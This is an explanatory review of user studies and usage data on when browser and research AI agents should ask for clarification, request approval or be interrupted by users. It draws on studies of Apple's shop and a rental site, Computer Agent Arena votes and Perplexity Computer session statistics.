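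Half the participants used a holiday rental site and half used Apple's online shop. The researcher carried out one task correctly and staged problems in others. One request was ambiguous, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several towns share. In another task, the agent got stuck in a loop because the option the participant wanted wasn't available. In a third, it chose the wrong dates or the wrong warranty. The rental group also had a task in which the agent was to pay for a booking, and the shopping group had one in which it opened a customer service chat.

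Participants consistently wanted to approve irreversible actions, but not every step before them. One wanted the agent to log in and add the payment method without reporting anything, then stop before the last click. Another expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked a few times, but to hesitate over larger sums. Participants wanted the agent to hand back control before contacting other people, even if the user had stopped watching. The students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues cared most about approving an email.

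Checking with the user just before the last click prevents an unwanted payment but may come too late to save time. If the agent picked the wrong dates at the start, it has to redo the booking, which is why the results of Zhou and colleagues' experiment on confirmation timing supported earlier checks.

Participants disagreed about whether an agent should ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Some were happy for it to guess when the possible paths led to similar outcomes. Others wanted it to ask, especially if they were still exploring. One worried about ending up on one product's page without ever learning that another product had the same name.

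Participants liked to see what the agent was doing on the screen, but they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch it in detail in everyday use. One said that watching it that closely wouldn't save much time or energy. Participants wanted explanations when the agent made a choice they hadn't specified or departed from an agreed plan. They were less interested in explanations of obvious steps, such as clicking the only button on a page.

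Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, and usually wanted to follow up with a new command. As one pointed out, the button doesn't help a user who isn't watching, so participants wanted the agent to notify them of problems. They also wanted to be able to send it back to an earlier step without starting again.

These wishes depended on familiarity, in this case with the website rather than the agent. Participants were comfortable delegating on a site they knew well, but on an unfamiliar one they wanted to see and confirm intermediate steps, even when little was at stake. One participant gave the example of registering a bus card for the first time. Ververs and colleagues similarly found that developers prefer to work more closely with an agent in unfamiliar code.

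Each participant used the agent in a single session, so the study can't show whether people want fewer check-ins after months with the same agent. Some participants expected a plan to be most useful before they knew how well the agent performed, but they were predicting their own behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view. Participants thought aloud while watching and answered questions after every task, which may have brought out wishes they wouldn't have in ordinary use. All of them worked at a technology company. The researchers present the results as ideas for later experiments to test, not as advice on which design is best.

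Real agents may be worse than a researcher at recognising when to stop. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed, but the study found that the agents lacked the "meta-cognitive abilities" needed to collaborate well. An agent that can't judge its own understanding will have trouble recognising when to ask.

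### People judge the process as well as the result

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared agents on tasks that users chose themselves. A user described a task, and two anonymous agents attempted it on identical cloud computers. The user watched both attempts, said whether each was correct and voted for the better one. The researchers analysed 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 users.

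Correctness mattered most to users. When both agents succeeded, users didn't consistently prefer the one that took fewer steps or responded faster. Wang and colleagues looked more closely at 100 selected cases and found that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed, if it had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to correct its mistakes. This was especially common in open-ended tasks, where there was no single correct result.

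People also seem to want to be able to follow an agent's work. CoAct-1, an agent that could run code in the background as well as click on the screen, did well on technical tasks but less well on everyday ones. Wang and colleagues think this was partly because some of its errors didn't show in the recording, which made its behaviour harder to interpret and trust.

Agents could also stop and ask the user for clarification. Win rates were higher when an agent asked one or two questions than when it asked none or many. The instructions averaged only about 17 words, so there was often something to clarify.

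This doesn't establish that the questions won votes. Both agents faced the same task, so easy tasks can't explain the pattern, but differences between agents could. Wang and colleagues single out Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator for asking effectively, and these ranked first and fourth. Suppose a strong agent wins 65% of its comparisons and a weak one 35%, whether or not they ask anything. Each does 100 tasks, and the strong agent asks a question in 50 of them and the weak agent in 10. The win rates are then

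with a question: (50 × 65% + 10 × 35%) / 60 = 60%

without a question: (50 × 65% + 90 × 35%) / 140 ≈ 46%.

Asking appears to help, although it made no difference to either agent. The low win rate after many questions could have a similar explanation, because an agent that is already lost may ask more questions.

The votes also provide little evidence about confirmations, because Wang and colleagues removed tasks that required internet accounts or payments, the tasks where Apple's participants most wanted the agent to stop. Even the most accurate agent in the comparison got only about 52% of its tasks right, so users might value questions differently with today's agents.

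### Research users seldom stop a long run

Perplexity's second study compares two of its products. Search answers questions, while Computer is an agent that people use mostly for research and for producing documents and other files. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, looked for cases where the same user had sent nearly the same opening request to both. Yang's own account of the study, published under the same title, explains that they used 10,000 such pairs and gives figures for how often each product stopped:

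| | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average machine work per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Requests with a pause for the user | 0.3% | 13% |
| Sessions with a pause for the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the user stopped at least once | 3.4% | 3.7% |

Computer showed approval prompts in 24.2% of sessions, asked open clarifying questions in 16.9%, and requested structured input, such as a choice from a list, in 2.3%. Even excluding approval prompts, it asked questions in more than four times as many sessions as users stopped it in. This matches Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stopped itself more often than users stopped it, but not the SWE-chat logs.

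Yang concludes that users largely trust Computer to finish a task once started. The comparison with Search is weak evidence for this, because a user has little time to stop an answer that takes half a minute. The contrast with coding is more striking, since Anthropic's figures imply that Claude Code users interrupt about once every three to five sessions, whereas Computer users stopped it in about one session in 27.

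Trust is one possible reason for that difference. Computer's users may also have left to do something else, as some of Apple's participants said they would prefer to do during low-risk tasks. Or they may have found little to object to in a half-finished report. The companies may also count stops differently.

Users did supervise the work afterwards. More of the follow-up requests to Computer than to Search asked it to check or extend what it had done. The rate of dissatisfied follow-ups was 55% lower for Computer, but the researchers inferred dissatisfaction from the tone of the user's next message, so someone who believed a wrong report would have sounded satisfied. The choice of pairs may also have favoured Computer. If people repeated a request there because Search had disappointed them, the sample contains an unusual number of bad Search answers.

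The study doesn't measure how long checking takes. Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer reduced the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36. The 36 minutes seem to consist of 26 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes that the researchers assumed for human oversight. They report that Computer would still save time if oversight took much longer. But 10 minutes would hardly be enough to check the sources of a long report, so the estimate doesn't show how much supervision users want or need.

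Perplexity has an interest in these results. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that three of the four authors work for the company, that it supplied the data and that the study includes no competing product. Yang, who is at Harvard, adds that the users were early adopters. These concerns matter most for the claims about time saved and quality. The pause and stop rates are simpler counts, though outsiders can't check them.

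### Should a research agent ask at the start or midway?

When an agent asks a question at the start, the user is still there to answer it. Suppose the developer at the online shop asks a research agent to compare payment providers. The agent can immediately ask which countries the shop sells to. But it may need ten minutes of reading to discover that some sources compare the fee per payment and others the total monthly cost, and that the cheapest provider depends on which measure is used.

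If the whole job takes 26 minutes, as in an average Computer session, and the developer is in a meeting until minute 26, the possible outcomes are:

| What the agent does at minute 10 | Correct report ready at |
|---|---|
| Stops and asks, and the developer answers at once | Minute 26 |
| Stops and asks, and the developer answers after the meeting | Minute 42 |
| Guesses correctly | Minute 26 |
| Guesses wrongly and redoes the last 16 minutes of work | Minute 42 |

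So if the developer won't see the question until the meeting ends, guessing is never slower than waiting, unless the guess leads to something irreversible or the developer doesn't notice that it was wrong. A failing test might reveal a wrong guess in code, but in a report the agent would have to say which kind of cost it had compared. Participants in Apple's study similarly wanted the agent to point out decisions they hadn't made themselves.

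*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes experiments on when clarification helps in long tasks. The researchers removed details from the instructions and, in some runs, let the agent ask for them from a simulated user who always had them ready. This design can isolate how much the timing of information matters, but real users may be in a meeting or not know the answer.

Answering clarifying questions can also make people less careful when they review the response. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered such questions spent less time reviewing the response, felt less need to check it, and accepted more violations of requirements related to the questions. For example, the developer might see that the report covers the right countries and overlook that one recommended provider doesn't support the shop's currency.

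The researchers acknowledge that people may have reviewed faster simply because the questions had made them familiar with the topic, but argue that faster reading alone wouldn't explain why they accepted more violations. They suggest showing users what the questions have settled and what remains open, and having the system check the related requirements more thoroughly. If opening questions also led users of research agents to accept more violations, that would be a serious drawback, because the user's reading is often the main check on the report.

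Plan approval is a compromise because it lets the user correct the agent's understanding before most of the work begins. Some of Apple's participants always wanted a plan, to check that the agent had understood them, while others wanted one only for long, complicated or risky tasks, including those they meant to leave running while they did something else. Cheng and colleagues note that other recent studies also found that users value being able to review and control plans.

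Users may also want to approve a plan because of cost. *Perplexity Computer in May 2026*, a personal newsletter (Zieminski, 2026), reports that Computer now drafts a plan and waits for approval before tasks that use a lot of the user's paid credits. Users had complained that the credits were gone before they could intervene. Some of the approval prompts in Yang's data may therefore have been about the cost of the run rather than a risky action, although the feature arrived late in the study period.

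Users can also steer an agent during a run without making it wait for them. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a scientific research agent that handles a user's message at the next safe point but obeys a stop command immediately. Users can choose how much it may do without approval, but even the most permissive setting never skips permission requests or confirmations of high-risk actions. If nobody is there to answer, the agent can stop spending money instead of waiting indefinitely. The paper explains how the system works, so it isn't evidence that users want these features.

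### Which coding findings apply here?

Researchers studying coding agents have logs from hundreds of thousands of sessions and the reasons users and agents stopped work. For browser and research agents, the large datasets in these studies come from one company and mainly show what people delegated. The most direct evidence about confirmations comes from 20 Apple employees and from 20 students studied by Pochampally and colleagues.

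In both settings, users want agents to stop before consequential actions. Agents also stop more often than users stop them, at least in the data from Anthropic and Perplexity. But the finding that experienced users interrupt more has not been tested for browser and research agents. In the Comet study, people who got access in July made nine times as many agent requests per person as those who got it in October, but they also had about five times as long to make them, so the difference per day of access was less than twofold. These figures measure how much people used the agent, not how closely they supervised it.

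Approval fatigue is also largely untested. Yang reports how often Computer asked for approval, but not how often users gave it or whether they read the request. The closest evidence is Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, but its participants reviewed only 18 actions each, probably too few to develop a habit of clicking "approve".

Some findings about coding agents probably apply to browser and research agents better than others. People who skim prompts in a code editor have no obvious reason to read them more carefully in a browser. But a developer who lets an agent run for an hour may be relying on tests and saved versions of the code, while someone using a research agent has no test for its conclusions and often no time to read every source.
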